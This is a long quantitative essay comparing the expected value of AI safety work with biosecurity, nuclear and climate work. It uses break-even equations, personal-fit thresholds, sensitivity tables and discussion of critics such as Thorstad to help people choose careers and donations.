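Counting only people alive today makes little difference in the table of current figures, where all the danger falls within ten years. The average victim would lose about 35 years of life in a pandemic during that period and 30 in an AI catastrophe at the end of it, so ageing slightly favours biosecurity. Jones makes a similar adjustment when he cuts the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million for a risk ten years away.

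### If good AI lets people live much longer

AI could also give present people far more years to lose. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that aligned superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If people can otherwise expect 40 more years, launching superintelligence immediately raises their life expectancy unless it has more than a 97 per cent chance of killing them:

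(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a very different answer. In its model, a planner should develop transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent, even if the technology raises economic growth to 30 per cent a year. An extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, so huge wealth does not make up for even a small chance of death. Extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra dollars in Bostrom's basic calculation.

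Longer lives raise the stakes of the transition, but they hardly change the ranking of causes, because someone who dies in a pandemic beforehand also loses the chance of a very long life. Let m be the average share of people that the non-AI cause kills before the transition, and L the number of years present people could expect to live after a good one. An AI catastrophe costs each person L years. A pandemic halfway to the transition costs each victim T/2 years before it and, with probability 1 − p, L years after it. The present-generation break-even equation is therefore:

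p/(1 − p + T/2L) = m × ρ

When L is very large, T/2L is close to zero and the equation has the same form as the original, with deaths in place of existential risk. If the transition is ten years away and L is 30 years, T/2L is 0.17.

The next table uses a ratio of 8.1 for biosecurity and 30 for nuclear work. The nuclear ratio assumes that effective nuclear spending is $100 million a year. AI safety is the better choice when p is above the figure shown.

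| Alternative to AI safety | All future people count | Present people, L = 30 | Present people, L = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Ord's risk | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Biosecurity, Cotra's risk | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| Nuclear, 0.05% chance of war a year | 0.3% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Nuclear, 0.5% chance of war a year | 9.5% | 56% | 48% |

The first column uses Ord's existential risk for the third row and Sandberg's estimate of the long-term damage from a war for the fourth.

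Ignoring future people changes the choice between AI safety and biosecurity only for those already close to break-even, such as someone who accepts Cotra's biological risk and puts p at 18 per cent. It changes the comparison with nuclear work for many more people, but that result depends heavily on the figure used for nuclear spending. If effective nuclear spending is $2 billion a year, the break-even values for L = 30 fall to about 0.5 and 5 per cent.

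Discounting shrinks the value of very long lives. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life now, compared with about 18 for someone with a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Another commenter on Lifland's post noted that many people would also refuse a gamble that offered a tiny chance of an enormous lifespan and otherwise immediate death.

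The prospect of long lives does count against campaigns to delay superintelligence, which are one kind of AI safety work. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8 per cent of humanity each year. If a good transition would save nearly all of them, a year's delay helps present people only if it lowers p enough to make up for those deaths. If p starts at 10 per cent, it has to fall by about 0.7 percentage points. A delay that lowered p by only half a point would leave people alive today worse off on balance, though it would be very good on any view that gives much weight to later generations.

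A critic in the discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* worried that people would quote such calculations to support racing ahead. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only present people is the correct view, or his own view, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

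## When should personal fit override the ranking of causes?

A person should choose a lower-ranked cause if their advantage in that work outweighs the difference between the causes. If a typical worker does R times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity, someone should choose biosecurity when their productivity, relative to the typical worker in each field, is more than R times as high there as in AI safety. Twofold and threefold differences are realistic, so fit can easily change which cause a person should choose when R is small, but hardly anyone can know in advance that they have a tenfold advantage.

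### The fit threshold

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines fit as a person's long-term productivity in a job, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Someone with a fit of 2 gets twice as much done as the average. Fit multiplies the good that an average worker does, so a person should choose the other cause when:

fit in the other cause ÷ fit in AI safety > R

The value of R comes from dividing one side of the break-even equation by the other:

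R = p/(1 − p) ÷ (hT × ρ)

If p is 25 per cent and hT × ρ is 0.1, R is 0.333/0.1, or about 3.3. Someone who would be an average AI safety worker needs a fit above 3.3 in biosecurity. Someone who would be half as productive as the average AI safety worker needs only 1.7. Many people who pass the threshold will do so partly because they would be poor at AI safety work. But the comparison should be between their best roles in each cause, since a weak programmer may be a good policy analyst.

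The table uses spending as a rough substitute for the number of people in each field. Its figures are based on spending of $100 million a year on nuclear work and a transition ten years away.

| Alternative to AI safety | Risk before the transition | ρ | R if p = 10% | R if p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 2% | 8.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Biosecurity | 0.3% | 8.1 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Nuclear war | 0.35% | 30 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
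| Nuclear war | 0.01% | 30 | 37 | 110 |
| Climate mitigation | 0.01% | 0.0016 | 700,000 | 2 million |

The higher estimate of biological risk comes from Ajeya Cotra and the higher estimate of nuclear risk from Sandberg, while the other three estimates are Ord's. An R below 1 means that a typical worker already does more good in the other cause than in AI safety. The R for climate mitigation as a whole is too high for any difference in talent to make up for it.

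### How much do people differ?

In ordinary jobs, the top tenth of workers produce about a quarter of the output, and the top hundredth produce 3 to 4 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). The top tenth therefore average about 2.5 times the mean output, and the top hundredth three to four times. *How good are the best?* (2012) cites a review of many studies in which the top tenth in professional and sales jobs produce only 80 per cent more than average. An R of 3.3 is therefore a high bar in ordinary jobs.

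Differences are larger in research and entrepreneurship. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* cites a study of leading contributors across several fields, in which the top tenth made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15 per cent. That puts the top tenth at five times the average. Start-ups are more extreme still. Among companies funded by the investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5 per cent hold more than two thirds of the total value, report Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*

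These measures probably exaggerate how much people differ in the good they do. One commenter on the review pointed out that bestseller lists and citations reward whoever is slightly ahead, because readers buy the leading book and researchers cite the paper that others cite. Another asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a scientist with 1,000 times as many citations. If that scientist had never been funded, someone else might have done nearly the same work.

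But large differences can also be real. Some projects succeed only if every step goes right, so a small advantage at each step multiplies. Suppose a plan to stockpile protective equipment has ten such steps, and two candidates to manage it would look similar in an interview. If one gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, the first will complete the plan about 60 per cent of the time and the second about 20 per cent.

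### Can anyone predict fit?

A person choosing a career needs to know how well they will do, but past results include a lot of luck. 80,000 Hours lists how strongly employers' selection methods correlate with later job performance. Structured interviews are the best at 0.42, followed by work samples at 0.33, unstructured interviews at 0.19 and years of experience at 0.07. The underlying studies mostly cover the first couple of years in a job, and predictions over a whole career are probably worse.

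A simple model shows how a correlation of 0.42 affects the fit threshold. The model assumes that output follows a log-normal distribution (a skewed curve that often fits such data well), that the top tenth of workers produce half the total, and that an interview score correlates at 0.42 with the logarithm of output.

| Productivity compared with the average | Workers who turn out this productive | Workers whose score predicts it |
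|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times | 12% | 6% |
| More than 3.3 times | 6% | 0.6% |
| More than 10 times | 0.7% | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |

About one worker in 17 is more than 3.3 times as productive as the average, but an interview would justify expecting this of only about one in 160. A few people have a tenfold advantage, but it is almost impossible to foresee. The ratio of a person's fit for one field to their fit for another can still reach 3.3 fairly easily, for example if they expect to be twice as good as average in biosecurity and 0.6 times as good in AI safety.

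A track record can be better evidence than an interview. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, predict later publications in mathematics, and early research output predicts a scientist's lifetime output even after allowing for luck. Success in invention may be partly predictable too. One reader told Daniel and Todd about a Canadian programme that rates inventions. Of those with its top rating, 55 per cent succeeded commercially, while none with its lowest rating did. Even so, Daniel and Todd finished their review slightly less confident that large, predictable differences are widespread.

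Success in one field also carries over only partly to another. 80,000 Hours describes a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after moving to another firm, which suggests that they owed part of their success to their old team. An excellent AI policy analyst would therefore probably be less exceptional in biosecurity, at least at first.

Even so, people can put too much weight on the ranking of causes. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, Todd worries that readers will become fairly good at something on the organisation's recommended list when they could have been outstanding at something ranked slightly lower. His example is a person who just about succeeds in economics but could have reached the top of psychology. This worry is sensible when R is 2 or 3, but not when it is 100.

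### Comparative advantage

Personal fit compares someone with other people in the same field. Comparative advantage also depends on what those people would do instead. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* defines it as the job in which a person does the most good after allowing for coordination with others.

Suppose Ana and Tom are the only candidates for one job in AI safety and one in biosecurity. R is 3.3, and an average biosecurity worker does one unit of good.

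| | Fit in AI safety | Good done in AI safety | Fit in biosecurity | Good done in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Tom | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ana is a better AI researcher than Tom. She would also do more good in AI safety than in biosecurity, because her fit is 2.5 times as high in biosecurity and the break-even threshold is 3.3. But if Ana takes the AI safety job and Tom takes the biosecurity job, they do 4.5 units of good in total, compared with 6.3 if they swap. Ana should work in biosecurity because Tom can nearly replace her in AI safety but not in biosecurity.

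The result depends on there being only one AI job. If AI safety could employ both of them equally well, they would do 7.3 units there, and both should go. It also depends on Tom's plans. If he has already decided to become a teacher, Ana should take the AI job.

*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that cases with two people and two jobs are rare, and that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. Most applicants don't know who else is applying or what those people would do if rejected. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with the job that looks best on its own, then asking the people hiring how good the next candidate is and what that candidate would otherwise do. An applicant can also ask how large a donation the organisation would accept in place of their work.

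People can also misjudge their comparative advantage by measuring themselves against a stronger group in one field than in another, a mistake that *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes as common. If Ana compared herself with the world's best machine-learning researchers to judge her fit for AI safety, but with ordinary graduates to judge her fit for biosecurity, biosecurity would look like a better fit than it is.

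### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours turned its main effort towards AI in 2025. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it says it will do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, though it will keep its old articles online. It still doesn't think everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. It acknowledges that its decision makes the other causes more neglected, and suggests somebody could start a separate advice service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

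80,000 Hours (2026) includes AI-enabled biological risk among the problems it considers the most pressing by a considerable margin, so a person who builds defences against engineered pandemics could be following its advice as closely as an alignment researcher.

Cotra gave three conditions that make switching from AI to biosecurity especially attractive:

- The person is dissatisfied with how unclear the effects of AI work often are.
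- They have a background in engineering or the hard sciences, such as mechanical engineering, materials science or physics. Biology helps too, but is less necessary than people assume.
- They want to solve technical problems with quick feedback rather than do communications and politics, but are not suited to machine-learning research.

The last condition is the strongest evidence because it both lowers the person's fit in AI safety and raises their fit in biosecurity. The first is weaker. Dissatisfaction can make people less productive or lead them to quit, but work that gives clear feedback doesn't necessarily have a large effect.

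### Are people scarcer than money?

Tyler John argues that biosecurity already has a clear plan and available funding, but lacks entrepreneurial people who can take on a large project and run it without much supervision. They don't need a background in biology. The plan, from Kevin Esvelt, is to delay the worst pandemics by restricting access to dangerous materials, detect them early, and defend people with protective equipment and cleaner air. John thinks that delay has mostly failed and that defence now needs the most work. He would send the next three to five undecided people of this kind into biosecurity rather than AI.

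If he is right, one founder can matter far more than one additional employee. Suppose a founder makes it possible to spend $5 million a year of biosecurity money that would otherwise go unspent. With weighted spending of $370 million and a k of 0.1, the extra spending removes 0.135 per cent of the biological risk. Suppose also that the founder's alternative is to become one more average researcher among 3,000 in AI safety, and that p is 25 per cent.

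| Choice | Existential risk removed, biological risk 0.3% | Existential risk removed, biological risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Found a biosecurity organisation | 0.03 basis points | 0.20 basis points |
| Become an average AI safety researcher | 0.08 basis points | 0.08 basis points |
| Found an AI safety organisation of the same size | 0.42 basis points | 0.42 basis points |

At the higher biological risk, founding the biosecurity organisation does more than twice as much good as joining AI safety as a researcher. But a person who could also start an AI safety organisation with $5 million of idle money would do more good by starting that one, in both columns. The shortage of founders is therefore a reason to choose biosecurity only for people who would not found an AI safety organisation.

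AI safety is short of such people too. According to Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them would take roughly four to eight years. Todd says AI organisations report shortages in operations, communications and policy, which are jobs for generalists. He agrees with John that pandemic work mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies. An engineer therefore has a better reason to switch to pandemic work than a good office manager, whom both fields would like to hire.

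### Why donors are different

A dollar buys the same thing no matter who gives it. A retired virologist and a retired programmer who agree about p, T and the available projects should therefore donate to the same cause, even if they should have chosen different careers. Donors can benefit from someone else's fit by paying an outstanding person to do the work.

A virologist who donates might be better at judging biosecurity proposals. This expertise is a form of fit, but it matters only if they choose projects themselves and find good ones that other funders have missed. If they give to a fund, they should follow the ranking.

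A shortage of people can also make a field a better choice for careers and a worse one for donations. A field with unspent money needs founders more than it needs another donation, unless the donor pays for recruitment or training.

### Switching costs and short timelines

Retraining for s years leaves only T − s years of work in the new cause, so R must be multiplied by T/(T − s). The next table shows how much higher a person's fit must be in biosecurity before they should leave AI safety, assuming that R is 3.3 and every year of work is equally valuable.

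| Years to the AI transition | Six months of retraining | Three years of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

With four years left, a three-year degree is worthwhile only for someone with an advantage that almost nobody could predict. A move that takes six months hardly changes the threshold.

The time needed to retrain can also be a reason to stay in biosecurity. Suppose a virologist would be equally good in both fields and would do 3.3 times as much good per year in AI safety. Moving achieves only 0.8 times as much as staying if retraining takes three of the four remaining years, but 2.9 times as much if it takes six months. Todd thinks people without an AI background can enter operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months, so the virologist should look at those roles before enrolling in a machine-learning degree.

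80,000 Hours advises people in every cause to consider plans that produce results sooner, although its own expectations for AGI have moved slightly later. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, called AGI by 2030 plausible. The organisation has since changed that wording to "within the next decade" and now considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030. Todd also says not everyone needs to plan for the earliest date. A senior official can use their influence now, while a new graduate has little influence yet and may do more good by building skills for a later transition.

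Someone who is unsure of their fit can test it before switching fields. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with a few hours of reading, then talking to people in the field, then doing a project that takes one to four weeks, before committing to an internship or a degree. For example, an engineer in AI policy could spend a month helping a biosecurity group design a cheaper respirator. They would lose that month if the result were ordinary, but an unusually good result would be better evidence of fit than an interview could provide.

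## Which disagreements reverse the ranking, and which do not?

Disagreements about the chance of AI catastrophe, the yearly biological risk and the tractability of AI safety are each wide enough to reverse the ranking of AI safety and biosecurity. Disagreements about the date of the transition or current spending usually matter only in combination, and disagreements about the size of the future hardly affect the ranking.

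### One input at a time

The base case takes p as 10 per cent, the transition as ten years away and the biological risk as 0.03 per cent a year, the average that Ord's estimate implies. Both fields have a k of 0.1. AI safety has $3 billion a year in effective spending and biosecurity has $370 million. R, the good a dollar does in AI safety relative to biosecurity, is then:

R = p/(1 − p) ÷ (hT × ρ) = 0.111 ÷ (0.003 × 8.1) = 4.6

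The table changes one input at a time. The range for p comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. According to the EA Forum summary, the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

The range for biological risk runs from the superforecasters' median to Cotra's figure, and the dates run from 2027 to 2050. k ranges from 0.01, which Jones uses in an example, to 0.15, the usual rule of thumb. The highest figure for AI safety spending assumes that $6.8 billion a year of new money arrives and none goes to biosecurity.

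| Input | Range | R across the range | Break-even value | Reverses the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe probability | 0.12% to 20% | 0.05 to 10 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Yearly biological risk | 0.00015% to 0.2% | 900 to 0.7 | 0.14% | Yes |
| Years to the transition | 1 to 24 | 46 to 1.9 | 46 years | No |
| Tractability of AI safety | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.5 to 6.9 | 0.022 | Yes |
| Tractability of biosecurity | 0.01 to 0.15 | 46 to 3.0 | 0.46 | No |
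| AI safety spending | $1 billion to $9.8 billion | 14 to 1.4 | $14 billion | No |
| Biosecurity spending | $200 million to $3.5 billion | 2.5 to 43 | $81 million | No |

Much of the public argument about p does not affect the ranking, because the estimates are all above the base-case break-even value of 2.4 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 50 per cent from Holden Karnofsky, over 80 per cent from Dan Hendrycks and over 95 per cent from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone who puts p at 5 per cent disagrees with all three, but should still give the next dollar to AI safety in the base case. The ranking is also the same whether Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports, or about 50 per cent, as *The Economics of p(doom)* reports.

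Estimates of biological risk differ by a factor of about 1,300, but AI safety work ranks higher across most of that range. The disagreement between Ord's estimate of 0.03 per cent a year and Cotra's 0.2 per cent matters more, because the break-even value lies between them.

Tractability alone would reverse the ranking only if doubling all AI safety work removed less than about 1.5 per cent of the AI risk, or if doubling biosecurity work removed at least about 27 per cent of the biological risk. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed 3 per cent for AI safety, which leaves it ahead by a factor of about 2. The usual figure for biosecurity is 10 per cent.

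### Two inputs at a time

The transition date, biosecurity's tractability, the biosecurity budget and the AI safety budget cannot individually reverse the ranking. If two of them take the values in their ranges that most favour biosecurity, the ranking reverses whenever one of the two is the AI safety budget, at $9.8 billion. The other pairs do not reverse it, although a transition 24 years away and a $200 million biosecurity budget together make the causes almost equal.

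The next table includes less extreme changes.

| Changes from the base case | R with only the first change | R with only the second | R with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%; biological risk of 0.1% a year | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Transition in 24 years; AI safety k = 0.04 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| AI safety k = 0.04; biosecurity k = 0.15 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Biological risk of 0.2% a year; transition in three years | 0.7 | 15 | 2.3 |
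| p = 1%; transition in three years | 0.4 | 15 | 1.4 |

The first row is the most troubling for AI safety. Many people would accept a p of 5 per cent, and a biological risk of 0.1 per cent a year is only half of Cotra's estimate. Neither change alone puts biosecurity ahead, but together they make it about 1.5 times as good as AI safety work.

### What cancels

Anything that multiplies the value of both causes by the same number leaves R at 4.6. This includes the number of future people, the average quality of their lives and any discount on benefits to later generations.

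Many doubts about existential risk work lower the value of AI safety and biosecurity by the same factor, so they do not change the ranking. Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that people may need in order to argue that existential risk work is overwhelmingly valuable, including that future human lives will be good, that adding good lives makes the world better and that future lives deserve little or no discount. If someone gives these three premises a 1 per cent chance of all being true, and sees no long-term value in either cause otherwise, the long-term value of both causes falls a hundredfold and their order stays the same.

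Another premise on the list, that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, does not cancel. If it can't solve them, people may still face engineered pandemics after the transition. Suppose this later risk totals 2 per cent and today's biosecurity work reduces it as effectively as it reduces the earlier risk. R then falls from 4.6 to 0.6.

A discount applied to only one cause also does not cancel out. Rethink Priorities' newer model discounts non-AI work by 40 per cent, which would raise R to 7.6.

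### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad's main criticisms of existential risk calculations appear in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which the journal *Ethics* published in 2024. He objects most of all to the use of cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long span. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is:

1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>

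Bostrom's claim that removing a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk is worth 100 million lives assumes that humanity could last another billion years. Thorstad points out that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires the risk per century to stay below about two in a million. Many people who prioritise the long-term future put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk of every century, including distant ones that people alive today can do little about.

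Thorstad also objects that calculations ignore background risk, the danger from causes that a project does not affect. He reworked Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for their $250 billion health programme to show the effect. On their survey-based estimate of biological risk, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life it saves. With a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100.

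This could be a strong reason to prefer global health to biosecurity, but AI safety needs the same correction. In Thorstad's model, ten billion people are alive at any time, and a project that removes 1 per cent of a biological risk b in this century adds this many years of life:

10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01b/r

For an AI safety project, b becomes the AI risk and r stays the same. Raising the total risk from 1 to 20 per cent therefore divides the value of both projects by 20 and doesn't change their ranking.

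The correction affects biosecurity and AI safety slightly differently, because AI is a large part of the background risk for biosecurity, while pandemics are only a small part of the background risk for AI safety. The factor 1 − p in the break-even equation already allows for this, and it raises R by only 11 per cent in the base case.

Confusing cumulative risk with yearly risk can reverse the ranking if the mistake affects only one cause. Suppose a biosecurity project provides ten years of protection, but an analyst credits it with reducing the full 3 per cent risk that Ord estimates for the century. The error lowers R from 4.6 to 0.46, so biosecurity wrongly appears more than twice as good as AI safety.

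In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that the value of reducing risk also depends on how soon the danger ends. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life at today's value. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century.

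That huge loss of value affects both AI safety and biosecurity. He leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period. That possibility matters more for the ranking because it determines whether biosecurity keeps its value after the transition.

Thorstad's remaining criticism concerns population. William MacAskill has described a future with 50 quadrillion people. Thorstad cites projections in which birth rates stay low and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

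With a future that small, the eight billion people alive today would be about a quarter of everyone whose life is at stake, so benefits to them would make a noticeable difference. The break-even p for biosecurity would lie between 2.4 per cent (the figure for the long-term future) and about 4 per cent (the figure for present people).

### Recovery and the quality of the future

Whether people recover from a catastrophe affects some causes more than others. Rethink Priorities notes that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought AI was 10 to 100 times less likely to cause extinction than to cause a global catastrophe. If the 10 per cent in the base case is actually an estimate for a global catastrophe, and people would recover from anything short of extinction, p is between 0.1 and 1 per cent and R falls to between 0.04 and 0.4.

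Smaller pandemics may also do more lasting damage than the base case assumes. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that wars and famines could reduce the number of future lives by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would, or even more, if populations do not make up their losses. If a pandemic that kills an eighth of humanity leaves every later generation an eighth smaller, such pandemics raise the biological risk by about half, as they do when only people alive today count. This lowers R to 3.0. Under the same assumption, nuclear risk rises about thirtyfold on Ord's figures.

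The equation also treats an AI catastrophe and an earlier extinction as equally bad. Let a good future be worth 1, a future after an AI catastrophe w, and a future after an earlier extinction e. Preventing an AI catastrophe gains 1 − w. Preventing an earlier extinction gains the average value of reaching the transition, minus e:

R = p(1 − w)/((1 − p) + pw − e) ÷ (hT × ρ)

The original equation sets both w and e to zero, but Rethink Priorities mentions several reasons they might differ. A misaligned AI might cause widespread suffering, leave nothing of value or do something milder. If humanity goes extinct, aliens with similar values might settle the same parts of space.

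| Assumption | w | e | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| A future under misaligned AI keeps half its value | 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| A future under misaligned AI is worse than extinction | −0.5 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Aliens recover half the value after extinction, but not after an AI catastrophe | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Aliens recover half the value in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The last row cancels out because both catastrophes destroy the same amount of value. The fourth row could be realistic if a misaligned AI spread through space and took resources that aliens would otherwise have used, though nobody knows whether aliens exist.

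AI safety work might also save futures that are worse than average, because an AI that follows its developers' instructions could still give great power to bad people. If those futures are only half as good as the average future without an AI catastrophe, R falls to 2.3.

### Work that does harm

Some AI safety research may speed up AI development. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which can attract investment and encourage companies to release stronger models sooner.

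Suppose a project has a chance s of doing exactly as much harm as it would otherwise do good. Its expected value is:

(1 − s) × good − s × good = (1 − 2s) × good

If the harm would be as large as the good, a 10 per cent chance that an AI safety project does harm removes a fifth of its value, and a 25 per cent chance removes half. In the base case, AI safety work stays ahead of harmless biosecurity work unless the chance of harm exceeds about 39 per cent. That limit falls to about 20 per cent if the harm would be three times as large as the good.

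Even a small acceleration of the AI transition could outweigh the benefit of extra safety funding. In the base case, an extra $1 million a year for AI safety lowers p by about 0.033 basis points. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each additional year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point. On that guess, bringing the transition forward by three hours would cancel the benefit of the extra money. An earlier transition also shortens the period in which a pandemic could happen first, but bringing it forward by a full year lowers biological risk by only about 3 basis points.

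The guess is very uncertain, and much of the safety field's work is unlikely to speed up AI. For example, testing whether a model deceives its users probably speeds up AI less than making the model better at long tasks. A funder should estimate s for each project, because an average for the whole field would undervalue the projects that speed up AI least.

Biosecurity research can backfire too. *High risk, low reward* gives a similar example from asteroid defence, where technology that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Scientists who make a pathogen more dangerous to prepare a vaccine may cause the outbreak they are trying to prevent, and publishing the method may help an attacker. If such research has a 30 per cent chance of doing as much harm as the good it was meant to do, it keeps only 40 per cent of its value, and R rises to 11 in favour of harmless AI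 safety work. Cleaner air and stockpiled masks carry much less of this danger.

If s is the same for both fields, it cancels out. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model made this assumption for its sample AI and biosecurity projects. Applying doubts about possible harm only to AI safety could reverse the ranking. In the least favourable of Duffy's scenarios, any effect had a 45 per cent chance of being harmful, and using that figure for AI safety alone lowers R to 0.46.

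### Beliefs that go together

Changing one input at a time can mislead, because people's beliefs about AI tend to be correlated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| People overstate catastrophic AI risks | 1.6 | 3.3 |
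| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The people most worried about AI thus tended to expect it sooner and to doubt that there was an easy way to control it. The evidence is limited, since only about a tenth of those invited replied and only 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers. Respondents also weren't asked to estimate p, T or k, and someone can doubt that an off switch will work but still think more research will help. Still, someone who thinks misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone may reasonably expect another research grant to achieve little.

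Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. On the first, the transition is three years away, p is 50 per cent and k for AI safety is 0.02. On the second, the transition is 30 years away, p is 2 per cent and k is 0.1. If they put the average of each input into the equation, R is 5.3. If they correctly average the good that each kind of work does on the two views, R is 1.6. R is lower because AI safety work is less effective on the view where the danger is greater, and biosecurity work has more time to help on the view where humanity is more likely to survive AI.

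Low estimates of AI risk by a given date can also reflect beliefs about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent by 2100 may therefore have a much higher p but expect the transition to come later. Using 0.12 per cent as p would then understate how dangerous the sceptic thinks the transition is.

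### Three consistent worldviews

The next table compares three hypothetical worldviews. In the first, AI progress is fast, alignment is hard and AI has also made pandemics more likely. In the second, AI stays mostly under control, but people spend decades using it to make pathogens. In the third, killing everyone is extremely difficult by any means. The two budgets and biosecurity's tractability stay at their base values.

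| | Fast and misaligned | Slow and misused | Extinction is difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe probability | 50% | 3% | 1% |
| Years to the transition | 3 | 25 | 50 |
| Yearly biological risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00015% |
| Tractability of AI safety | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R | 8.2 | 0.15 | 17 |
| Better cause | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI safety |

Someone who expects fast, misaligned AI should choose AI safety even if they doubt that the work will achieve much. Biosecurity would rank higher only if k fell below about 0.0024, meaning that doubling the whole AI safety field would remove less than 0.2 per cent of the risk.

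For someone who mainly fears misuse, biosecurity beats AI safety by a factor of more than six. This result doesn't require an extreme estimate for any input, because a low p, a long wait and a raised biological risk all favour biosecurity.

AI safety ranks above biosecurity for people who think extinction is hard to cause, even though they put p at only 1 per cent. If only p changed to 1 per cent in the base case, biosecurity would rank higher. But these people's reasons for doubting that AI would cause extinction also apply to pandemics, and lower their estimate of the biological risk much further.

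That doesn't mean they should donate to AI safety. Removing 1 per cent of a 1 per cent risk would save, on average, at most 800,000 people alive today. Achieving this by raising AI safety spending by a tenth for 50 years would cost $15 billion, or about $19,000 per life. If they care mainly about people alive today, GiveWell's recommended charities are several times better than either cause.
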